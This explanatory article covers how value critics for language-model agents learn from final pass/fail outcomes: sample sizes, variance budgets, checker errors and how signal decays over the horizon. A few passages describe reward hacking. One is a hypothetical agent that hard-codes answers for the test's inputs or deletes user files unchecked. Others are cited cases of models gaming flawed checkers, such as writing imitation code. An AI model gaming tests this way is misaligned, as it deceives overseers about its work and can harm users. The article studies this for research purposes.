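# How far from the outcome a learned value critic can be trusted

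## What a value critic learns from outcomes

A value critic is a model that predicts, partway through a task, how the task will end. One example is a chess program's estimate of its winning chances from the current position. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying things and receiving scores. Researchers now train critics for language-model agents, which work through a task over many steps by issuing commands and reading the results. Such an agent often receives a single score, after its last step. The critic has to learn from many of these final scores how to estimate the value of an unfinished attempt, and this is harder the further the attempt is from its end.

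### An agent, 100 steps and one score

An agent that repairs programs might start from a bug report and take 100 steps, opening files, searching the code, editing lines and running commands. A test then runs on the program and returns 1 if the repair works and 0 if it doesn't.

Real training runs look much like this. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter language model to fix reported bugs in Python projects. An attempt scored 1 if the final patch passed the tests and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty if it ran too long. *VerlTool* (2025), a training framework for agents that use tools, also requires the agent to terminate normally, so an attempt that times out or crashes scores 0.

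The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule or model that chooses the next action, here the language model that writes the commands. A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, and a *prefix* is the part of it up to some step. The *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps in the attempt, here 100, so at step 40 the remaining horizon is 60. The *outcome label* $R$ is the 1 or 0 at the end of the attempt.

A prefix contains the commands so far and their outputs, but not the machine's full state, which includes every file and running process. Neither the policy nor an ordinary critic can see that full state.

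### Value and advantage

The *value* of a prefix $s$ is the expected final score if the policy carries on from there. With scores of 0 and 1, that is a probability:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R \mid s] = P(\text{success} \mid s, \pi).$$

Suppose that by step 40 the agent has found the faulty function but has not edited it. We could copy the machine 1,000 times at that moment and let the policy finish every copy. If 300 of the repairs pass, the value at step 40 is about 0.3. This kind of average over completed continuations is called a *Monte Carlo estimate*.

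The value of a prefix depends on the policy $\pi$ that continues from it. Golubev and colleagues' model solved 11% of the tasks in a standard set of software bugs before training, about 20% after fine-tuning on its own successful attempts, and 39% after reinforcement learning. A policy's success rate on a task is the value of that task's first prefix, so the average starting value more than tripled on the same tasks. The untrained model's main trouble was badly formatted commands. A prefix in which the agent has already located the bug has a much higher value under a policy that can format the edit correctly than under one that garbles it. A critic fitted to last week's attempts estimates values for last week's policy, so it goes out of date as training changes the policy.

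To compare actions, let $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability of success if the agent takes action $a$ at prefix $s$ and the policy makes every later choice. The *advantage* of the action is how much it beats the policy's average action at that point:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

If running the failing test at step 40 raises the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.36, its advantage is +0.06. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, because no reward arrives before the end, the advantage also equals the expected change in value from one step to the next, $\mathbb{E}[V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t)]$. Credit for a single step is therefore a difference between two values, and it is often small. An error of 0.1 in either value can turn this +0.06 into a penalty.

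### One score becomes 100 training targets

A *critic* is a learned model $\hat V$ that estimates $V^{\pi}$. It is usually a language model modified to output a single number at each position in the text instead of a next-word prediction.

Nobody knows the true value at step 40, so the standard recipe pairs every prefix of an attempt with that attempt's outcome. If the repair passes, all 100 prefixes get the target 1, including the one at step 12 where the agent was reading the wrong file. If it fails, all 100 get 0, including the one where the agent correctly found the bug. (Some methods replace the outcome with the critic's own estimate from a later step, a practice known as bootstrapping.)

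For one attempt this looks absurd. It works on average, because many attempts pass through similar prefixes and end differently. The squared-error loss for one attempt is

$$L_{\text{SE}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(\hat V(s_t) - R\big)^2.$$

If a prefix has success probability $p$ and the critic outputs $v$, the expected squared error is $p(1-v)^2 + (1-p)v^2 = (v-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The first term is zero when $v = p$, so the best prediction is the success probability. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses the same fact for partial trajectories of models that control robots. The remaining term, $p(1-p)$, comes from randomness in the outcome, and no critic can remove it.

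The usual alternative is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big[R\log \hat V(s_t) + (1-R)\log(1-\hat V(s_t))\big].$$

Cross-entropy has its minimum at the same place, $v = p$, but penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than squared error. If the critic gives 0.01 and the repair passes, the squared error is 0.98 and the cross-entropy is 4.6. At 0.001, the squared error barely changes, while the cross-entropy rises to 6.9. The choice of loss may not matter much in practice. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a standard critic with each loss on mathematical solutions from a fixed policy, then measured how often each critic could tell whether the value had risen or fallen between two points in a solution. The critic trained with squared error was right 50.5% of the time and the one trained with cross-entropy 50.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

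Training on every prefix goes back at least to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem, labelled each solution only by its final answer, and trained a model to predict correctness after every token (a word or piece of a word). It learned more slowly at first than a model that judged only whole solutions, but eventually outperformed it. *EarlyEval* (2026) applies the same labelling to agents. Its predictors re-score a run at every step and stop it once the outcome looks settled.

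The 100 targets from one repair are all copies of one sampled outcome, so *EarlyEval* puts all the prefixes of an attempt in either the training data or the validation data. Otherwise, a predictor could score well on the validation data by memorising how particular attempts ended.

Training a value model on outcomes doesn't always teach it the probability of success. *Seer* (2026) trains a value model for research agents on pooled attempts by several language models, and shrinks the success label more the further a prefix is from the end. If the shrinkage were 1% per step, a prefix 60 steps before a certain success would get a target of about 0.55. The resulting scores rank prefixes by both likely outcome and closeness to completion, and are not the success probability of any one policy.

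### The critic as baseline and as judge

Policy training makes actions more likely when they led to good results and less likely when they led to bad ones. "Good" needs a reference point, since passing the test on an easy repair says little about the steps taken. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, typically gets that reference point, or baseline, from a critic. Without discounting or bootstrapping, the estimated advantage of step $t$ is just the outcome minus the prediction:

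$$\hat A_t = R - \hat V(s_t).$$

With a prediction of 0.3 at step 40, a passing repair gives that step +0.7 and a failing one gives it −0.3. At step 95, with a prediction of 0.95, a pass earns only +0.05. PPO then adjusts the policy while limiting how far one update can go. Let $\rho_t$ be the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old. PPO maximises the average of

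$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ might be 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely than before, making it likelier still brings no further gain.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, warns that when the critic's predictions drift, the advantages drift with them and spoil the policy's updates. It adds that the critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it roughly doubles the memory needed. The warning about drift applies most to PPO with bootstrapping, where the critic's estimates partly replace the real outcome. In the plain form above, a wrong baseline makes the updates noisier but does not change their average direction, because the prediction depends on the prefix and not on the action taken there.

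Even so, the critic alone determines which steps within an attempt get more credit than others. When we subtract the advantages of two neighbouring steps, $R$ cancels, leaving $\hat A_t - \hat A_{t+1} = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$.

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the critic. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, which is the attempt's score minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so GRPO does not separate good steps from bad ones within an attempt. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a critic, over more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts. With more attempts per update, GRPO matched or beat PPO,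 though it needed larger batches at longer horizons.

A critic can also choose actions directly. Gao and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks with at most 40 steps. At each step, the policy proposed four actions, the researchers tried each distinct one in a copy of the game, and the agent took the action whose result the critic valued most. The success rate was 70.4%, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote among the four proposals. Most of the gain came from the critic's values for unfinished attempts, since a control that only identified actions that would finish the task immediately reached 59.5%.

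A critic used as a judge has to rank the better of two actions from the same prefix higher, whereas a baseline should be at about the right level. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Outcomes to Steps* that a critic can order actions poorly even when it has respectable explained variance, the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions account for.

### Sparse, rare and noisy outcomes

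Sparsity is one of three separate difficulties that tend to get lumped together. An outcome is *sparse* when the only score comes at the end. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write this as a reward of zero at every step before the final step, $H$. The repair task has a sparse outcome even for an agent that succeeds half the time. *DeepSeekMath* gives sparsity as one reason to do without a critic, because scoring only the last token makes it harder to train a value function that is accurate at every token.

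Success is *rare* when most scores are 0. If one repair in 100 passes, a batch of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no success, and a critic that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.01. Rare success also hurts GRPO. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when no attempt in a group succeeds, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores. The same happens when every attempt succeeds. Golubev and colleagues removed tasks that their agent had never solved, which they judged probably unsolvable.

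An outcome is *noisy* when attempts that deserve the same label can receive different ones. Some of the noise comes from chance in the continuation, because the policy samples its actions. *Divergent Paths* (2026) works with tasks on which identical starting conditions produce both successes and failures. If a prefix has a value of 0.3, outcomes of 1 and 0 are both valid samples, and averaging enough of them gives the right value.

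A faulty checker is worse because averaging doesn't correct its errors. Suppose the test wrongly rejects 10% of good repairs and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones. A prefix with true value $V$ then gets a 1 with probability $0.9V + 0.05(1-V) = 0.05 + 0.85V$, and more data only brings the critic closer to that probability. The gap in value between any two actions shrinks by 15%. Golubev and colleagues ran their tests 50 times and discarded tasks whose results changed between runs. Most of these changes came from calls to outside services or floating-point inaccuracies.

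### Value and correctness

Even a perfect checker measures only what its rule covers. Suppose the agent can see the test, and at step 60 it adds a line that returns the expected answer only for that test's inputs. The value jumps to nearly 1, although the bug is still there. Similarly, if the agent deletes a user's files and no test checks for them, the value doesn't fall. Cobbe and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in mathematics, where some solutions counted as successes because they reached the right answer, even though their reasoning was flawed.

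A step's value can differ from its correctness even when the policy isn't cheating. A correct diagnosis at step 20 has a low value if the policy cannot write the fix, and a mistaken edit barely lowers the value if the policy reliably notices the failure and reverts it. *SCAN* (2025) makes the same point about step labels that researchers obtain by letting a model finish the solution. These labels measure how likely that model is to reach the correct answer from that step, not whether the step is correct.

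*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares a model trained on 860,000 samples, with each step labelled by whether continuations from it reached the correct answer, with one trained on 264,000 samples in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. The continuation-trained model was much worse at finding the first mistake in a solution, scoring 40.1 against 56.5 on F1 (which here balances accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions), despite having about three times as much training data. It was slightly better at picking the best of eight finished solutions, at 65.9% against 64.9%, though a simple majority vote beat both at 66.2%.

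Training on labels for individual steps is called *process supervision*, and it produces a "process reward model". *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature uses this term both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that predict whether the attempt will succeed. Only the second kind is a value critic, and a high score from it at step 60 of the repair means that the test will probably pass.

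## How many outcomes it takes to value one step

Even when the test measures exactly the right thing, a single pass or fail carries little information about the value of a prefix. With success probability $p$, the outcome has variance $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$, every outcome misses the true value by 0.5. Averaging $n$ independent outcomes reduces the typical miss, or standard error, to

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

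For the 1,000 copies of the machine at step 40, of which 300 succeeded, this gives a standard error of 0.014. Researchers have often chosen $n$ by intuition. *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions* (Sajed, Chung and White, 2018) lists earlier studies that ran from 10 to 5,000 continuations per state to get reference values, with no guarantee of accuracy. For a 0/1 outcome at $p = 0.5$, 10 continuations give a standard error of 0.16 and 5,000 give 0.007.

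### Telling two actions apart

Suppose the repair agent could either run the failing test or open another file, and we run $n$ continuations after each action. If both success probabilities are near $p$, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold (80% "power"), the true gap $\Delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for $n$ gives

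$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}.$$

At $p = 0.5$, detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 9,800 continuations per action, and halving the difference quadruples that number. In the earlier example, running the test raised the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.36. Detecting that difference takes about 960 continuations per action, so the 1,000 copies were barely enough.

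Policy training can work with much less certainty about each step, because independent errors partly cancel over many updates. They don't cancel this way for a judge that must pick one action immediately. With 100 continuations per action and a true difference of 0.02, the better action gets the higher estimate about 61% of the time, with ties broken at random.

### The budget for changes in value

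Whether 0.02 is an unusually small difference depends on the length of the attempt. Fix the policy and the task, and let $V_t$ be the true value after $t$ steps, so that $V_0 = p$ and $V_H$ is the outcome $R$. The current value is already the average of the values that the next step could lead to:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1} \mid s_t] = V_t.$$

A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. The value can rise or fall at the next step, but its expected change given the prefix and the policy is zero, because $V_t$ already includes any predictable change.

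It follows that changes at different steps are uncorrelated. When we square the total change from $p$ to $R$ and take the expectation, the cross terms vanish and only the squared changes remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}\big[(V_{t+1}-V_t)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-p)^2\big] = p(1-p).$$

*BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity for language-model reasoning, but it holds more generally. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses it to check whether people revise their beliefs rationally. In that paper's example, someone watches two fair coin tosses and tracks the probability of two heads, which starts at 1/4. If the first toss is heads, the probability moves to 1/2 and then to 0 or 1, and the squared changes sum to 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0 and stays there, for a sum of 1/16.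 The average is 3/16, which is 1/4 × 3/4.

The identity applies even though the repair agent cannot see the machine's full state, because it only requires each prefix to contain the one before it. It does not apply to a critic's estimates, which can drift in predictable ways, or to a policy that changes during the attempt.

So the squared changes add up to at most 0.25 on average, however long the attempt is. If $H$ steps contribute equally, the root-mean-square change per step is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/H}$. Substituting this for $\Delta$ in the formula for $n$ cancels $p(1-p)$ and gives $n \approx 15.7H$. The table shows the result for $p = 0.5$. Its last column multiplies the total number of continuations for both actions by the number of steps each continuation has to run.

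| Steps in the attempt | Typical change per step | Continuations per action | Agent steps to compare two first actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 157 | 3,140 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1,570 | 314,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 15,700 | 31.4 million |

The number of continuations grows in proportion to the horizon, and the cost of running them grows with its square.

Later steps are easier to value because values move towards 0 or 1 as the attempt proceeds, and outcomes vary less there. With an equal split, step $t$ needs about $15.7(H-t)$ continuations on average, or roughly 16 for each remaining step. An action 25 steps before the end of a 100-step attempt would need about 390. The equal split may also overstate the influence of early steps, since in some tasks their effect on the outcome fades exponentially with distance.

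For an agent, the budget also has to account for randomness in what commands return. If the agent runs the failing test at step 40, it might get a helpful error message, which raises the value from 0.30 to 0.50, or an unhelpful one, which lowers it to 0.22. If the two are equally likely, running the test has an advantage of only +0.06. The rest of the change in value depends on which message comes back, so the advantages of actions are typically smaller than the changes in the table.

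### When a few steps decide the outcome

In real attempts, some steps change the value much more than others. Wang and colleagues measured a fall of 0.992 when a mathematical solution went from a correct statement about one case to the false claim that $x=0$ was the only answer. In another solution, a correct counting step raised the value by 0.430. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) ran 50 continuations from each step of solutions by small Qwen3 models. In one geometry problem, the model flagged a possible mistake in the coordinates of one point and found a sign error, and its chance of reaching the correct answer rose from about 52% to 94%. About 14 continuations from before the step and 14 from after it would be enough to detect a jump of that size.

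The budget limits how common such steps can be. An attempt has on average at most $p(1-p)/d^2$ steps that change the value by $d$ or more. That is at most 1.6 steps for changes of at least 0.4, and at most 25 for changes of at least 0.1. This bound doesn't depend on the attempt's length, so in a 1,000-step attempt, at least 975 steps on average change the value by less than 0.1. Du and colleagues found that steps with a confirmed change above 0.1 were relatively rare.

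A large jump takes few outcomes to confirm once we know where to look, but finding it means testing many steps. If 100 steps have no effect and we test each at the 5% level, about five will look important by chance. Du and colleagues faced this problem, and the standard correction for it missed more of the real changes, increasingly so in longer solutions. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for "pivotal" tokens that needs fewer outcomes. The search estimates the change in success probability across a whole segment, splits the segment if the change is large, and repeats the process on the pieces. However, a rise and a fall inside one segment can cancel out, so the search can miss both.

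*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran 64 continuations from every token and flagged a token when the success probability fell by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors. A probability of 0.6, for example, had to fall by about 0.24. Processing 1,610 solutions took 4,047 GPU-hours, and 358 of them contained at least one flagged token. The paper then drew new continuations around the first flagged token in failed solutions. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% succeeded when they started just before the token and 23% when they started just after it. Because these continuations were new, the gap does not come from selecting tokens whose success rates had dropped by chance. But the threshold is too high to detect small changes, so the test leaves open how much of the total change in success probability comes from the unflagged tokens.

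When an attempt's value is near 0 or 1, its remaining steps can be expected to change that value very little. At a value of 0.02, the expected squared changes over all remaining steps add up to only 0.0196. This may be why the Phi-4 Technical Report, which found pivotal tokens rare on very easy and very hard tasks, restricts its search to questions with a success rate between 0.2 and 0.8.

If the probability of success is exactly zero, no number of continuations helps. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small language model on graph path-finding problems that it never solved. One of their methods estimated the value of every intermediate step from continuations. All the continuations failed, so every step had an estimated advantage of zero, and running more made no difference. Adding easier graphs to the training data eventually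 got the model to solve the harder ones. It is difficult to know whether a value is really zero, because 50 failures in a row are still compatible with a success probability of nearly 6%.

### Errors in the checker

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. The earlier example of a faulty test generalizes. If the test passes a share $a$ of bad repairs (the false-positive rate) and rejects a share $b$ of good ones (the false-negative rate), every difference between two values shrinks to $1-a-b$ times its true size. With 10% errors of each kind, a true difference of 0.02 becomes 0.016. At $p = 0.5$ the variance of the label stays the same, so the number of continuations needed rises by a factor of $1/0.8^2$, or about 1.6, from 9,800 to 15,300.

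Checker errors increase the number of continuations needed by more when success is rare. At $p = 0.05$, the same error rates raise the number about fourfold, because false positives outnumber true positives and add their own variance. Without the false positives, it would be only 12% higher than with a perfect checker.

The values of $a$ and $b$ depend on the checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At $p = 0.5$, the first would multiply the number of outcomes needed by 1.2 and the second by nearly four.

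Software tests mostly err in the more harmful direction, by passing wrong programs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that public tests check conditions any correct program must meet, so failing them is reliable evidence that a program is wrong, but passing them doesn't prove it is right. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on a standard set of software bugs that found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Because the attack deliberately searched for such patches, an ordinary agent's false-positive rate may be much lower.

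Several groups have trained policies with deliberately corrupted scores. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived the same factor, $1-a-b$, for GRPO and tested it on a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote Python programs. Accuracy rose when the factor was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory predicts that, as long as the factor is positive, random errors only slow learning down. This fits the calculation above, in which extra outcomes make up for the errors.

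In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems, corrupted the test results during training, and evaluated the model on 90 other problems with the correct tests. In the main experiment, whenever they reversed results, they did so for a whole group of attempts at the same problem at once. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score from 0.890 by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by two points, although the confidence intervals include larger drops. At 40%, the score dropped substantially.

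How much label error training can tolerate depends on which labels are wrong together. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it but leaves their relative sizes unchanged, so on average the useful signal shrinks to $1-2q$ of its original size, where $q$ is the share of groups reversed. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual attempts, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups at the same rate and 0.900 with no corruption. They did only two runs with individual reversals, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Individual reversals are more relevant to valuing a step, because they mix up which attempts succeeded.

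All of this assumes the error rates are the same after every action. Suppose action A has a true value of 0.30 and action B a true value of 0.25, but B tends to produce code tailored to the test, so 20% of its bad repairs pass, compared with 5% of A's. With no false negatives, A's label averages 0.335 and B's 0.40. More data brings the critic's estimates closer to these averages, which makes it more likely to rank B above A.

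A policy can learn to exploit errors of this kind. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. But when the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code with arbitrary numbers as its output. Gupta and Joshi put its final accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The false-positive rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the damage.

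### A million prefixes, 10,000 labels

Few people would run 1,570 continuations from every step, so critics are usually trained on complete attempts, with each attempt's outcome copied to all its prefixes. 10,000 attempts of 100 steps then give a million labelled prefixes but only 10,000 independent outcomes. If half the attempts succeed, the standard error of the average label is $\sqrt{0.25/10{,}000} = 0.005$. Treating the million prefixes as independent would give 0.0005, which is ten times too small.

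The extra prefixes are still useful as examples of what the middle of an attempt looks like. What they lack is fresh evidence about how attempts end. If the 10,000 attempts cover 500 tasks, each task's first prefix has 20 outcomes, which gives a standard error of 0.11 at $p = 0.5$. By step 40 the attempts at one task have usually diverged, and nearly every prefix has exactly one outcome. (Branching extra continuations from an intermediate state is a way to buy more.)

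AlphaGo, the program that beat a professional Go player in 2015, is the classic example. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained its value network to predict the winner from successive positions in human games. Neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and share a result, so the network memorised each game's result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones.

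They then had the program play more than 30 million games against itself and kept one position from each. A supervised policy played the opening up to a random point, the next move was random, and the stronger policy whose value they wanted to estimate played the rest. Training error was now 0.226 and test error 0.234. The human data set had 29.4 million positions from only 160,000 games, so the self-play set had about as many positions but almost 190 times as many outcomes.

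Human games and self-play games may differ in how predictable they are, so their test errors of 0.37 and 0.234 aren't perfectly comparable. The gap between training and test error is better evidence of memorisation, and it fell from 0.18 with human games to 0.008 with self-play games.

Silver and colleagues also found that the network's error in human games was highest in the opening and fell as the game went on. Even a perfect critic would show this pattern, because the unavoidable part of the error, the average of $V_t(1-V_t)$ for a 0/1 outcome, shrinks as the attempt nears its end. A larger error on early positions therefore isn't enough to show that the critic values them less accurately.

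### What a critic gains from similar prefixes

AlphaGo's network had only one outcome per position, so it could not average repeated results from the same position. Yet a single evaluation was nearly as accurate as playing out games from the position with the strong policy, and it used 15,000 times less computation. This was possible because training on 30 million games had in effect averaged the outcomes of similar positions.

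A simple model shows what this buys. Suppose a critic estimates the value of a prefix by averaging the outcomes of $k$ similar prefixes from separate attempts, whose true values differ from the target's by $\beta$ on average. The expected squared error is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} + \beta^2.$$

With $k = 100$, $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the typical error is 0.07, compared with 0.5 for a single outcome. Raising $k$ to $10{,}000$ only lowers it to 0.05. Sharing outcomes removes noise, but it helps only to the extent that prefixes the critic treats as similar have similar values.

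This condition is harder to meet when comparing actions. The prefixes that follow two candidate actions are identical except for the last step, so a critic is likely to treat them as similar. If it averages them together, it can estimate their average value correctly but miss the difference between them. This would account for Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that a critic with respectable explained variance can rank actions poorly.

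Some methods rely on an explicit assumption about which steps can share outcomes. Du and colleagues had only 50 continuations per step to detect changes in value, so they assumed that the value stays constant over stretches of a solution and then jumps. This let them pool the continuations within each stretch. They tested the assumption by checking for trends within the stretches.

Yang and colleagues share evidence across a tree of attempts that branch from common prefixes. Their model treats each branch's value as its parent's value plus a random change, and assumes smaller changes when the parent's success rate is near 0 or 1. To estimate a branch's advantage, they multiply the raw difference between the branch and its parent by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is close to 1 when the branch has many outcomes and the parent's success rate is well away from 0 and 1. It is close to 0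 when the branch has few outcomes or the parent's success rate appears to be near 0 or 1. This reduces noise, but it would also remove most of the measured change when a late step really does reverse the outcome, such as a careless edit that breaks a repair that was almost certain to pass. The full method beat an earlier tree-based method by an average of 2.1 points across five reasoning tests with a 4-billion-parameter model. It also chose branching points differently and rewarded shorter endings, so sharing evidence may account for only part of the gain.

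A neural network's sharing assumption is implicit in the features it has learned to treat as similar, and those can mislead it. The geometry solution that Du and colleagues examined contained another moment of self-doubt, worded almost the same as the one that exposed the sign error. It had no effect on the chance of success, while the one that exposed the error raised it by 0.42. A critic that gave both steps the same credit would assign each about +0.21.

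## How evidence about early steps fades before the outcome

If later steps tend to undo the effects of earlier ones, assuming that all steps have equal influence overstates the influence of the early steps. An early choice then has little effect on the outcome, so the outcome contains little evidence about it. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) derives a formula for how far back from the outcome a learner can still tell good steps from bad ones. The paper covers both factories and language models, and the factory version is easier to follow.

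### A production line with one final check

An item passes through $H$ steps, and a check at the end returns 1 or 0. After each step the item has a hidden quality grade, such as "within specification", "marginal" or "defective". Nobody records these grades, so only the final check shows whether a step went well. For a language model, Emadi defines the grade as the meaning of the text so far, so two wordings of the same intermediate result have the same grade. The grade must include everything from the past that affects the next grade.

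A step that goes well and a step that goes badly lead to different probabilities for the grade that follows. Call these $P$ and $Q$. Emadi measures how far apart they are with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(P\|Q) = \sum_z \frac{(P(z)-Q(z))^2}{Q(z)}.$$

Its value right after the step is the squared signal strength, $D$. With two grades, $D = 0.2$ could mean that a good step leaves 72% of items in the better grade and a bad step leaves 50%.

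The remaining steps then treat both kinds of item alike. The contraction rate $\eta$ (eta) is the largest share of the divergence that can remain after one step. At $\eta = 1$ all of it can remain, and at $\eta = 0$ the next grade doesn't depend on the current one. Overlap pushes $\eta$ below 1. For example, if polishing repairs some defective items and damages some good ones, we can't be sure whether an item that is within specification afterwards was defective before.

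In one of Emadi's examples, a good item moves to the three grades with probabilities 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01, and a defective item with probabilities 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. These two distributions overlap by $0.20 + 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.35$, the smallest overlap between any two grades, so $\eta$ is at most $1 - 0.35 = 0.65$. This rule follows from a general bound that Raginsky (2014) proves in *Strong data processing inequalities and Φ-Sobolev inequalities for discrete channels*.

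### A two-state chain by hand

Suppose items have only two grades, good and bad. At every step an item keeps its grade with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1, and the final check passes good items. One item starts good and another starts bad. After one step, their probabilities of being good are 0.9 and 0.1. After two steps, the first item's probability is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and the second's is 0.18. After three, they are 0.756 and 0.244.

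The gap shrinks by a factor of 0.8 each time, from 1 to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512. Chi-squared divergence uses squared differences, so $\eta = 0.8^2 = 0.64$. In general, $\eta = (1-2q)^2$ for a switching probability $q$. The last column below shows how many outcomes we would need from each starting grade to detect the gap with the earlier test (5% level, 80% power).

| Steps before the check | Passes if good now | Passes if bad now | Gap | Outcomes per starting grade |
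|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.336 | 0.33 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.446 | 0.11 | 340 |
| 20 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 | 29,500 |
| 30 | 0.5006 | 0.4994 | 0.0012 | 2.6 million |

With an equal split, the number of outcomes grew in proportion to the remaining horizon. Here, ten more steps multiply it by about 87.

### The critical horizon

Applying the contraction once for each of the $H-t$ remaining steps gives the signal-decay bound:

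$$\chi^2(\text{outcome if step } t \text{ was good} \,\|\, \text{outcome if it was bad}) \le \eta^{H-t} D.$$

A test whose false-alarm and miss probabilities add up to at most $\epsilon$ then needs at least $(1-\epsilon)^2/(\eta^{H-t}D)$ outcomes. Dropping the $\epsilon$ term and solving for the distance gives the simplified critical horizon,

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(nD)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

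With $n = 10{,}000$ outcomes and $D = 0.2$, the numerator is $\ln 2{,}000 = 7.60$. The horizon is $7.60/0.163$, or about 47 steps, at $\eta = 0.85$ and about 72 steps at $\eta = 0.90$. Ten times the data adds $\ln 10/\ln(1/\eta)$ steps, only about 14 at $\eta = 0.85$. Extending the horizon from 47 to 72 steps with data alone would take about 60 times as many outcomes.

Emadi applies these numbers to a chip-making process with 50 stages, and concludes that the process needs an intermediate check at $\eta = 0.85$ but that the final test is enough at $\eta = 0.90$. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the bound is only a necessary condition, and a step within the horizon may still be too far from the outcome to test. At the 5% level and 80% power, the bound on $n$ becomes about $15.7/(\eta^{H-t}D)$. Then 10,000 outcomes for each alternative reach back at most 30 steps at $\eta = 0.85$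 and 46 at $\eta = 0.90$, so the first stages are too far from the final test in both cases.

Emadi tested the theory on synthetic chains with ten grades and 40 steps. For $\eta$ of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the divergence fell exactly as the formula predicts, but those chains attain the bound by construction, so the match mainly checks the algebra. In a more informative simulation, Emadi gave a simple classifier 1,000 outcomes from each of two starting conditions. At $\eta = 0.7$, its accuracy was 89% one step before the end and fell to chance at about 23 steps, close to the predicted limit of 26. At $\eta = 0.8$, the predicted limit of 41 steps was longer than the chain, and accuracy declined without reaching chance. Emadi did not measure $\eta$ in a language model, so the critical horizon of a real agent remains unknown.

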